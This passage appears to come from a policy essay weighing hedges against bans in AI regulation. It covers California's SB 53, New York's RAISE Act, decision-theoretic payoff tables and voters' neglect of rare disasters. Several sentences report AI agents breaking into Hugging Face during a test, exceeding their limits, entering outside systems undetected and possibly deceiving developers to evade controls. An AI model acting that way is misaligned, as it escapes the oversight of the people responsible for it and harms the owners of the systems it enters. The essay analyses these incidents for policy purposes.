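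An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a rule they wrote when they knew little. Its effect depends on which side can more easily prevail when the date arrives. When 16 surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act were about to expire, Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. But it let its ban on certain semi-automatic weapons lapse in 2004 by not voting to renew it. For AI, an expiry date would suit a severe restriction adopted on thin evidence, because its supporters would have to make their case again. An expiry date is riskier for a duty to report incidents, because companies could escape the duty by blocking a single vote. A compulsory review that left the duty in force would be safer.

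## How hedging against surprise differs from blanket precaution

Many supporters of early action on AI want governments to collect accident reports, hire people who can test models, and plan for emergencies, while letting development continue. Critics aimed their objections about contradiction, cost and capture mainly at bans and licences, so those objections may not apply to these measures. Neither Sunstein nor Jonathan Wiener opposes this kind of preparation, and Wiener has recently recommended some of it. But anyone can call a restriction a hedge, so it helps to have a way to tell the two apart.

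### Five tests for a hedge

A hedge is a limited measure that helps in many possible futures and leaves the activity lawful. A proposal is closer to a hedge, and further from a ban, the more of these tests it passes:

- *Limited cost*: someone can say roughly what the measure will cost, and the sum is small beside the loss it might reduce.
- *Usefulness in many futures*: the measure does some good whether AI proves harmless, causes gradual damage or causes a sudden disaster.
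- *Reversibility*: a government can drop the measure later without having lost something it cannot get back.
- *No prohibition*: companies may go on developing and releasing AI.
- *No need to name the threat*: the measure makes sense before anyone can say what will go wrong, and it would still work against a danger that nobody had listed.

A moratorium would stop even dangers no one has listed, but it costs so much that a government could hardly justify one without naming a specific danger. It therefore fails both the last test and the test of cost.

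| Measure | Limited cost | Useful in many futures | Reversible | No prohibition | No named threat needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with a broad definition of an incident |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it covers dangers that break no law |
| Government testing capacity | Depends on the budget | Yes | Yes, though lost staff are hard to replace | Yes | Partly, since most tests look for a known danger |
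| Emergency powers | Low until someone uses them | In many kinds of emergency | On paper | Until someone uses them | Yes |
| Licensing | Often high | In some | With difficulty | No | No, since a licence needs a safety standard |
| Moratorium | No | Mainly if AI is very dangerous | Yes, except for the lost time | No | No, because of its cost |

Incident reporting and other duties to inform the government are probably the clearest hedges. The Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required developers of the most advanced models to report their safety tests and security measures. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) estimates that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. They would also have had to prepare the reports, but a company that already tests its models could do that with little extra work.

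Testing capacity is a better hedge than any particular test. A test of whether a model helps with pathogens will not reveal an unrelated danger, but the people who designed it can begin work on a new test when a new question arises.

Some measures fall in between. A licence that the regulator must grant within 30 days unless it objects would be much closer to registration than to a ban. Acemoglu and Lensman consider keeping a new technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen, which prohibits only part of the activity.

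A measure that fails the tests may still be right. If evaluators found that a model gave reliable instructions for making a deadly virus, few people would object to a ban on selling the model, even though the ban would fail the tests because it targets a named threat and prohibits something. The tests help identify measures that a government can adopt without such evidence.

### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover

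California's SB 53, the successor to the vetoed SB 1047, passes most of the tests. An analysis for the California State Assembly called it "a very light-touch approach". The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), does not ban any model. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and to regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Developers of frontier models, which the law defines by the amount of computation used to train them, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

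The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the law's $500 million threshold, and 0.005% for one with revenue of $20 billion. The low cap limits the cost of the law, but a rich company might rather pay than disclose something embarrassing.

SB 53 does worse on the last test because it lists the threats it covers. It counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. If a popular medical model gave thousands of patients slightly wrong doses over several years, the developer would not have to report it under SB 53, because the harm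 would not come from a single incident or from any of the listed kinds of conduct.

Even a listed danger may go unreported under SB 53. Most incidents that developers must report involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody has reported deaths or injuries from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a test. Whether OpenAI had to report it therefore seems to depend on how a lawyer interprets that exception.

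New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began with a broader definition. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, and a critical failure of technical controls, if either was evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. That would have covered the Hugging Face break-in much more clearly. But the same bill would also have banned a developer from releasing a model that it judged to create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*.

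Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amended law, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the ban on release and defines catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents as SB 53 does.

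The amendments to the RAISE Act removed a prohibition, which made it more like a hedge, but they also narrowed what companies must report, which made it less like one. Companies reasonably want a precise list of what to report, but such a list is least useful when the danger is a surprise. A legislature could keep the list and add a general clause. US railway law has a similarly general clause for whistleblowers, which protects workers who report any "hazardous safety or security condition".

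New York can correct its law more easily than California can. Both states require yearly reviews, but California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. New York gives a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The office's yearly report, due from 2028, may also include anything the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so its staff could write about a danger outside the list. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours and will pay the office's costs, according to BillTrack50.

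According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final RAISE Act does not protect whistleblowers. California's SB 53 does, but its special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed something alarming would have to rely on California's general law, which protects reports of illegal conduct and might not cover a danger that broke no law.

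### How good a hedge has to be

A hedge that imposes few burdens is still of little use if it does nothing in an emergency. The following invented payoffs, in arbitrary units, compare three policies in three futures. AI proves harmless in the benign future, does gradual damage in the slow-harm future, and causes a disaster without warning in the sudden-harm future.

| Policy | Benign | Slow harm | Sudden harm |
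|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 40 | −200 |
| Hedge | 97 | 80 | *x* |
| Ban | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The hedge loses 3 units if AI is harmless and gains 40 if the damage is slow, because the government notices sooner and responds better. The ban gives up most of AI's benefits for a modest but certain result. The unknown *x* is how well society would do in a sudden disaster after hedging.

Under maximin, which compares only the worst outcomes, the ban is the better choice unless *x* exceeds 10. That would require a hedge that leaves society better off in a disaster than it would be without advanced AI, and few hedges could do that.

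Minimax regret is less demanding. A policy's regret in a given future is the best payoff available in that future minus the policy's own payoff, and the rule selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest. If *x* is −50, the best available payoffs are 100 in the benign future, 80 in the slow-harm future and 10 in the sudden-harm future.

| Policy | Benign | Slow harm | Sudden harm | Largest regret |
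|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 40 | 210 | 210 |
| Hedge | 3 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Ban | 90 | 70 | 0 | 90 |

Minimax regret selects the hedge here. The ban's largest regret is the 90 units it loses if AI is harmless, and the hedge's largest regret is smaller as long as *x* exceeds −80. If *x* were −150, the hedge's largest regret would be 160, so the rule would select the ban.

The choice between hedging and waiting depends much less on *x*. Even if the hedge achieved nothing in a sudden disaster, leaving *x* at −200, it would still beat waiting on average if slow harm were more than 7.5% as likely as the benign future. Showing that hedges fail in a disaster therefore adds little to the case for no precautions and much more to the case for a ban.

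An option nobody would choose can change which policy minimax regret selects, which is a well-known flaw of the rule. Suppose *x* is −50 and someone proposes shutting down every large computer, with payoffs of −100, −100 and 60. The shutdown's largest regret is 200, so the rule rejects it. But including it raises the best possible payoff in a sudden disaster from 10 to 60, which raises the hedge's largest regret to 110, and the rule then selects the ban. An advocate could exploit this by adding an extreme proposal to the list.

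The ban's payoffs are also generous, because they hold only if it works everywhere and creates no new danger. If a rival country's AI could still cause a disaster that reduced the ban's payoff to −100, the hedge would be the better choice even under maximin whenever *x* exceeded −100.

Neither rule uses probabilities. With these payoffs, if the only possible futures are the benign one and the sudden disaster, a ban does better on average than a useless hedge only when the disaster's probability is above about 29%. If the disaster were 100 times worse, that threshold would fall to about 0.4%. So people may disagree about a ban because they have disasters of different severity in mind.

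### Paying to keep options open

Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, want governments to avoid overregulating now while becoming able to regulate well later. They make four assumptions:

1. Transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, may well arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, or how best to manage its risks and benefits.
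3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

The last assumption is essential, because a government that could recruit experts and write sound rules within a month could safely wait. It is also quite plausible, since private salaries for AI specialists can be many times higher than public ones, and both the United States and the European Union struggle to hire. Bullock (2026) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute receives ten times the funding of its US counterpart. Winter and Bullock suggest a "reserve corps" of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency.

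They also want regulators, not legislatures, to define which models a law covers. SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure excludes the research behind the run. An agency could have revised the threshold much faster than a legislature.

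Winter and Bullock reject both a ban on AI research and a licensing system like the one for new medicines, because governments are bad at predicting technology. They cite a 1992 US law on home taping that personal computers soon made almost irrelevant. But they are just as critical of hasty deregulation. A 2025 proposal would have stopped US states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. They argue that Congress, which passed only 27 laws in 2023, would have been unlikely to reverse the measure. The test of reversibility can therefore count against blocking rules as well as imposing them.

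The strategy is radical because Winter and Bullock would have governments spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on keeping options open. They argue that even if a measure had a 95% chance of being useless, a 5% chance of helping with such an important transition would repay the cost many times over.

This is not a limited cost, and the argument for it has the same weakness as other arguments from enormous stakes. Suppose a programme has a 5% chance of working and, if it works, would reduce the probability of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points. Using Posner's minimum estimate of $600 trillion for the cost of extinction, the programme is worth $3 billion. That would justify far more than a few extra salaries, but it still limits how much should be spent. Money spent on AI also cannot be spent on pandemics, and political capital is scarce.

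The measures are much more modest than the slogan. Reporting duties, whistleblower protection, better hiring and standards for protecting models from theft would not require anything close to unlimited spending. A government can adopt them on an ordinary budget.

An option to regulate later can also lose its value over time. Wansley (2016), in *Regulation of Emerging Risk*, argues that agencies put off rules for new technologies because they have to gather so much information first. Meanwhile the industry consolidates and gains political power, so by the time the agency has its evidence, it can no longer act on it. His examples are fracking, e-cigarettes and self-driving cars. *Social Control of Technological Risks* similarly describes environmental regulators having to catch up with products already in use. Wansley's remedy, a temporary moratorium combined with experiments that the agency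 coordinates, would be a prohibition rather than a hedge.

Winter and Bullock offer a partial answer with conditional rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs. Legislators would vote on the rule before the industry grew stronger, and companies would be free to continue until the event happened. But someone has to specify the event, so a rule that applies once a model can design a pathogen won't cover a danger that nobody thought to include.

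### Adaptive regulation and coping

Wiener and Rowell (2026), in *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, argue that an emerging technology differs from an established one in ways that affect regulation. Regulators know little about it at first, and it keeps changing. It may have extreme consequences, good or bad, and people may react to the rules, for example by evading them.

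Their default is adaptive regulation, rules that officials plan from the start to review and change as evidence arrives. This reduces the harm from a mistaken rule, provided someone carries out the review. Governments rarely correct old rules, as Thierer points out, so a promise of later review means little without a date and a person responsible. Frequent changes also have drawbacks. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024) supports the approach but acknowledges that it can lead to insufficient oversight and depth.

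Adaptive regulation is a way of making rules, so an adaptive rule is not necessarily a hedge. A moratorium that officials reviewed every six months would be adaptive, but it would still prohibit the activity. Adaptation mainly helps a policy meet the test of reversibility.

Periodic review may also be too slow for an extreme event, so Wiener and Rowell recommend specifying the possible extremes and planning for them with scenarios. An agency might rehearse what it would do if copies of an AI agent spread across thousands of company networks over a weekend. Scenario planning on its own only covers disasters that someone has imagined, but people who rehearse one emergency also learn whom to call and which powers they lack, which may help in another. Wiener and Rowell include extreme opportunities, so officials would also have to ask whether a rule might prevent an exceptional benefit.

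Advocates of hedging want governments to plan for coping with harm as well as preventing it, because people react to rules. Suppose a law covers models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and a developer finds a way to get the same abilities with slightly less. A government that relied only on the law would be unprepared, whereas helping hospitals and power companies repair their software beforehand would still provide some protection.

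### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor give coping an even larger role. In a May 2026 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who argued that the dangers of AI justify "extraordinary" government action. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it restricts an activity because of harms that nobody has demonstrated, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. A moratorium by presidential order would have all three features, while a law funding better school security would have none. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification they want for it, though they do not reject precaution altogether.

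They doubt that restricting access to AI would work for long. Nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known. They estimate that freely downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones. To gain more than a few months, a government would have to control which models people could publish and tighten those controls as AI improved. They compare this with the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and officials eventually lifted those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

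Resilience is the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, whatever its source. When worms first spread through the internet, companies fixed their software faster and paid people to report flaws, and nobody banned computers. Automated tools later became far better than people at finding flaws. Anyone could download them, but defenders benefited because they had fuller access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor would treat biological attacks similarly, by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would hinder attackers whether or not AI had helped them.

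Their history of cybersecurity is encouraging but not conclusive. They concede that attackers had the advantage for a while, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and they expect AI to cause trouble for poorly defended schools and hospitals. The older tools also needed a person to direct the attack, while some agents in the 2026 incidents found and exploited weaknesses on their own.

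Narayanan and Kapoor object to burdening companies for what malicious customers do, but OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. A rule about how developers contain their agents would therefore burden the party directly responsible. It would also be less extraordinary, by the essay's criteria, than a limit on what companies may sell.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic case for resilience in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted it with anticipation, which means predicting particular dangers and preventing them. Anticipation works well when people understand a danger and can tell where it will strike. But when they are guessing, they may use their resources on the wrong danger and have too little left for the real one. Wildavsky preferred to build up general resources, such as wealth, knowledge and good communications, which help against almost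 any danger. Marchant and Stevens apply this idea to emerging technologies whose risks nobody can predict, and propose shifting much of governance from analysis in advance to limiting harm afterwards.

Resilience is the kind of hedge most likely to raise *x*. A hospital with offline backups and staff who can work on paper will cope better with a sudden attack, even an unfamiliar one, whereas better information helps mainly when there is time to act on it.

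Resilience costs AI companies little, but hospitals, schools and taxpayers have to pay for it, and many separate organisations have to do their part. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government is not good at passing the laws, providing the money and coordinating the agencies that this requires. It is also unclear whether voters would keep paying for it.

### Harm from the hedges themselves

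A hedge can create risks of its own. For example, some of the unauthorised actions that British government testers recorded in 2026 involved real outside systems. A badly contained test can expose the public to the danger it is meant to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in the safeguards. A terrorist who stole the results might find them very useful.

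Reporting systems have a similar weakness, because a collection of incident reports may list flaws that nobody has fixed. SB 53 therefore exempts such reports from public records requests and limits access to reports about internal use. This lowers the risk of theft, but outside researchers learn less. California's yearly summary of incidents, with names removed, is a modest attempt to reduce both risks at once, which Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, calls a "risk-superior move". But outsiders would learn little from a summary that removed too much.

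These risks are usually small enough to manage. Emergency powers are a more serious problem, because they impose almost no burden when a legislature grants them but may last for decades. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, and the Biden administration relied on it more than seventy years later for the AI reporting rule. Even supporters of the rule might worry about how far a president could stretch a wartime law.

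Winter and Bullock take the danger of abuse seriously and deliberately leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals. They say that in the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, the government appears to have misused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a domestic AI company over a contract negotiation. But they acknowledge that a government might need the same powers in a real emergency, for instance to force changes to a dangerous model.

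Winter and Bullock accept that the classic catastrophes, such as losing control of a superintelligent system or a terrorist attack with an engineered disease, would require fast action by the executive above all. They leave out the powers for such action, which makes abuse less likely but probably also lowers *x*.

A reasonable compromise might be for a legislature to let officials suspend one named model for 14 days and require a court's approval for any extension. The power would cover surprises, since officials would not need to prove a danger from a fixed list, and the deadline would limit the damage from a mistake. These limits would not stop a government willing to defy the court. Winter and Bullock suggest White House oversight of agencies as one safeguard for regulatory powers in general, but it offers little protection when the abuse comes from the White House.

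### Harm that is fast and irreversible

Hedges are weakest against a disaster that is over before anyone can respond. New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports is strict for a regulation, but a cyberattack can spread around the world in less than a day. Resilience helps only if enough people and institutions survive to recover. If AI caused human extinction, the hedge would achieve no more than waiting, and *x* would be −200 in the invented table. Both maximin and minimax regret would then select the ban.

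Someone who expects a fast, irreversible disaster has a consistent reason to reject hedging as inadequate, but that reason depends on a ban working. Winter and Bullock reply that AI research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states, so a ban might not prevent the disaster either.

They could also reply that good preparation may prevent a disaster from being sudden. If government testers discovered the dangerous behaviour in time, officials could treat it like a slow harm, with a payoff of 80. Suppose testers would succeed half the time and the hedge would otherwise achieve nothing. Its average payoff in the sudden-harm future would be (80 − 200)/2 = −60, which is just good enough for minimax regret to select it. The break-even chance of success is about 43% under minimax regret and 75% under maximin. (A strict follower of either rule would not accept an average here, because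 it relies on a probability.)

Nobody knows whether testers could do that well. In 2026 they caught agents exceeding their limits before any lasting catastrophe, which is mildly encouraging. But the Indian organisations whose systems AI models had entered did not notice the intrusions, and a more capable model might also hide its behaviour from its developer. Funding research into how often tests miss concealed behaviour would meet all five criteria for a hedge, and the results would show how much protection the other hedges could give.

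## Whether voters and governments keep up precautions against a threat nobody sees

A precaution protects people only while a government keeps paying for it. Hospitals have to keep testing their backups, and agencies have to keep hiring people who can test AI models, through years when nothing happens. Political scientists have studied this problem with floods, storms and epidemics, and their evidence suggests voters are less to blame for poor preparation than many people assume.

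### Why societies neglect rare catastrophes

Jonathan Wiener calls societies' neglect of rare catastrophes the "tragedy of the uncommons". The name plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which people who share a resource, such as a fishery, each take too much and ruin it. Communities can overcome that problem because they learn from experience to cooperate. They can't learn this way from rare catastrophes, and Wiener identifies three further reasons why societies neglect them.

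*Unavailability*, the reverse of the availability heuristic, makes a danger without memorable examples seem unlikely. *Mass numbing* means that concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims, so people may feel more for one trapped miner than for a hypothetical million dead. *Underdeterrence* occurs when the law gives too little reason for caution. The threat of a lawsuit or prison usually makes a company more careful, but it has little effect if the disaster would also destroy the company, the courts and everyone who might sue. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when a company causes more damage than it can pay for.

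Wiener therefore criticizes neglect as well as excess. The public often worries more than experts do about a danger recently in the news, but he expects the reverse for rare catastrophes. According to slides from an OECD conference, rare extreme risks also become relatively more important as a society grows safer and richer. Still, not every expert fear deserves a law, and Wiener's warning about countervailing risks applies here too.

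### Votes for relief but not for preparedness

If Wiener is right, politicians should gain little from preparing for disasters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this on American floods, storms and other natural disasters, which are much more familiar than the catastrophes Wiener has in mind. If voters ignore preparation even for floods, they are unlikely to reward it for a threat they have never seen.

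Healy and Malhotra compared federal spending with county results in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They counted payments such as compensation for lost crops as relief, and projects such as flood control as preparedness. They then tested whether the president's party did better in a county when spending there rose, controlling for lasting differences between counties and national swings in each election.

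Increasing relief spending from $1 to $10 per person over three years raised the governing party's share of the vote by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no significant effect, and the margin of error allows for a gain of at most about 0.12 points from the same increase.

Yet preparedness was the better investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within a four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run. By their estimates, a president would gain about 370 votes by spending $10 million on relief but none by spending it on preparedness, even though that would save the country $150 million. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

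The $15 figure is famous but imprecise. The margin of error in the underlying regression runs from about $3 to $27, and that range leaves out any uncertainty about the interest and depreciation rates that Healy and Malhotra assumed. The figure is also an average for past projects, and if officials chose the best ones first, the next would save less, as Healy and Malhotra acknowledge. But even $3 for every $1 would be a good return.

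In the same study, only relief paid directly to individuals won votes. Relief that benefited a whole community, such as clearing debris, had no detectable effect, and neither did spending on preparedness. Voters may therefore have been rewarding money they received rather than favouring relief over prevention. Healy and Malhotra found little support for the idea that voters have short memories, because spending in the year before an election had much the same effect as spending over three years.

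Morvan and Paty (2023) found a similar pattern in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, a study of mayors' re-election. Natural disasters reduced a mayor's chances, and prevention plans reduced the damage to the town's budget, but voters did not reward the plans. They did reward mayors who reduced debt, so a mayor whose plan kept the town solvent might still benefit indirectly.

### What people say when someone asks them

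Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that political scientists have drawn the wrong conclusion from such results. An election shows whether voters rewarded a policy, but not whether they wanted it or had even heard of it. So they asked 2,932 American adults directly in 2021 and repeated some of the questions with 2,104 people in 2023.

When respondents had to choose a priority, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Majorities of Republicans and of people who distrusted the government also chose prevention. Respondents then judged imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for either prevention or relief. Spending on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending on relief.

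People may give a pollster the answer that sounds responsible, so Gilens and colleagues also looked for state ballot measures devoted to natural disaster prevention between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82% of the 11 that legislatures had put on a general election ballot, compared with 75% of all measures that legislatures put on those ballots over a similar period. With only 11 cases, the difference isn't meaningful, since one more defeat would have lowered the rate to 73%. But the result does show that voters will pay for prevention when a ballot measure asks them to. The surveys used volunteers from an online panel rather than a random sample, so their exact percentages are less certain.

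Both sets of findings can be true. Real voters seldom learn what their government has spent on flood defences, whereas Gilens and colleagues told respondents exactly what each governor had done. Politicians may also underestimate how much voters value preparedness. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of research on state legislators, reports that legislators typically think people care more about help after a disaster. A legislator who believes this has no reason to advertise preventive work, so voters never get the chance to reward it.

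Doubt about whether prevention works may also matter. In *Do Voters Prefer Relief Over Preparedness*, Hartmann describes an experiment in rural Malawi where participants chose between two hypothetical candidates with different disaster policies. He reports that they rewarded relief more than preparedness, and suggests that people value effective preparation as highly as relief but expect it to fail.

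An American experiment supports the idea that beliefs about effectiveness matter. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes*, asked 2,618 people to divide $100 million between disaster preparation and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparation, a far larger share than it gets in the federal budget. Some respondents first read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. On average, they gave preparation about $5 million more, a modest increase given the size of the claimed savings.

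Bechtel and Mannino also found that people who had lived through a disaster were no keener on preparation than anyone else, whether exposure was measured by their own accounts or by official records of damage and injuries. Patience was a better predictor of support for it. *Disaster Relief Over Climate Action*, published in The Journal of Politics, used a survey of more than 600,000 people to study the severe floods in Germany in 2021, and found that direct exposure barely altered people's concern about the climate. These studies give little support to the expectation of some advocates of AI regulation that a visible accident will win the public over. However, an AI accident might be more surprising than a flood and so teach people more.

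### Why success looks like waste

If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, it has about a 4% chance of happening during a four-year term. For a politician who pays to prevent it, there is about a 96% chance that the spending will make no visible difference before the next election, because the disaster would not have happened anyway. In the other 4% of cases, voters will still see little if the precaution works.

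The year 2000 computer problem is the best-known example. Many programs stored years as two digits, so engineers feared that computers would read "00" as 1900 and fail. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars worldwide finding and repairing faulty software. Scattered failures occurred when the date arrived, including one that affected the processing of American spy satellite data for several days, but there was no collapse. Many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax.

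A quiet New Year is weak evidence that the repairs were pointless. If necessary repairs had a 90% chance of producing a quiet night and pointless ones a 99% chance, someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should lower their belief that the repairs were necessary only from 50% to about 48%.

Italy, Russia and South Korea began their Y2K repairs late and spent much less than the United States, and they too had few serious failures. The economist John Quiggin and other critics have used such comparisons to argue that much of the spending was excessive and that fixing many systems after they failed would have been cheaper. The comparison is not perfect, because countries that did little still received corrected software from American suppliers, and some depended less on computers. But it suggests that the programme as a whole was larger than necessary, even if many individual repairs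 were essential.

If a government adopts precautions against AI and no disaster follows, it will not know whether they were worthwhile. Opponents will call the money wasted, while supporters can claim credit even if no disaster was ever going to happen. The year 2000 problem had a known mechanism and a deadline, after which engineers could compare repaired systems with unrepaired ones. Loss of control over AI has neither, so an official who wants to defend the precautions later should plan a comparison in advance, for example by recording how often testers find a dangerous fault before release.

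### Asteroids and pandemics

Some precautions against rare disasters have lasted for decades. Large asteroid impacts are rare, but Terik Daly of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory called them "a legitimate concern" at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022). In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least one kilometre wide, and it had by 2011. Congress set a harder target in 2005 for asteroids at least 140 metres wide. NASA's annual budget for this work grew from less than $10 million in 2010 to about $150 million in 2019. In 2022 a NASA spacecraft deliberately struck a small asteroid and changed its orbit.

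Preparation for pandemics has been less steady. In 2006 California bought three mobile hospitals, about 2,400 ventilators and 50 million protective masks because its governor feared a flu epidemic. In 2011, during a budget crisis, the state cut the $5.8 million a year it spent on maintaining them. When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, most of this equipment was gone or out of date. The federal government had also used up most of its stockpile of protective masks in the 2009 flu pandemic and never fully replaced them.

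Unavailability cannot explain this difference. Pandemics are much more common than asteroid disasters, and California dropped its precaution only two years after a pandemic began. How each programme works seems to explain the difference better. Asteroid detection is cheap, one agency runs it, and Congress can check its progress by counting the asteroids found. Each discovery is also permanent, and astronomers value it whether or not the object is dangerous. Masks and ventilators wear out, several levels of government share responsibility for them, and nobody uses them in a normal year.

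Asteroid detection is not a pure case of foresight, however, because there have been visible warnings. In 1994 astronomers watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark marks as large as the Earth, and in 2013 a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than a thousand people. The programme also missed the target Congress set in 2005. By the 2020 deadline, NASA had found fewer than half of the asteroids. The two programmes suggest that a precaution is more likely to survive if officials can measure its progress while they wait, though two cases cannot establish a general rule.

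Most precautions against AI are more like stockpiling masks than cataloguing asteroids, because they have to be renewed. A catalogue of asteroids stays useful for decades, but a test written for one generation of models may be worthless for the next, so a testing agency needs new money every year. Its results are also harder to count than asteroids, though it could publish how many models it has tested and how many of the faults it reported have been repaired.

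### What a crisis changes

*Policy Shock* (2017), which Jonathan Wiener edited with Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear and Kimberly Krawiec, compares responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises to examine the common assumption that governments act after a disaster. Crises open the way to new rules, but the kind of rule varies greatly, and sometimes little changes.

Congress responded differently to two major oil spills. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in 1989, it passed a law that raised shipowners' liability and phased out single-hulled tankers. The Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010 killed 11 workers and released far more oil, but Congress passed no comparable safety law. The government did break up the agency that oversaw offshore drilling and tighten the drilling rules, though the next administration relaxed some of them in 2019. Governments can even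 draw opposite lessons from the same accident. After Fukushima, Germany began closing its reactors at once, while France kept nearly all of its own.

The response to a disaster seems to depend on what was politically possible beforehand, which interests are organised, and who investigates the cause. *Policy Shock* gives particular attention to the last. A special commission has to start from nothing while people are angry. A permanent body such as the US National Transportation Safety Board, which has investigated accidents since 1967, already has staff and methods and can compare a new accident with hundreds of old ones.

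### AI precautions before the summer of 2026

Several precautions against AI were weakened or withdrawn before any serious incident occurred. On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The rule requiring developers to report their safety tests never took effect. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

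The European Union postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law that postponed them also bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people or child sexual abuse material, from December 2026. Legislators thus delayed duties whose benefits are hard to see and banned systems that cause a harm everybody can recognise.

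That contrast fits Wiener's theory, but the theory only partly explains these decisions. The Republican Party had pledged in its 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, so Trump was keeping a promise rather than taking advantage of voters who had forgotten a danger. Anthropic explained its decision by pointing to competitors, and it does not answer to voters. The EU's high-risk duties mostly address known problems such as unfair hiring tools, and the Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

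Other decisions went the opposite way, and the theory of neglect would not have predicted them. California and New York both enacted laws on catastrophic risk in 2025, before AI agents had attacked anyone's systems during a test. The US Senate also refused almost unanimously to block state AI laws.

Opinion polls also fit the theory badly. Wiener expects experts to worry more than the public, but in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025), 51% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15% of the experts surveyed. However, Pew asked about AI in daily life, so respondents may have been thinking of jobs or fake videos instead of catastrophe. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this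 slowed development, and 9% preferred faster development.

Such a large majority in the polls does not guarantee lasting precautions, because elections depend more on how much people care about an issue than on how many agree. People can favour AI rules but vote on the price of food, in which case a politician who repeals the rules will lose few votes.

### After the incidents

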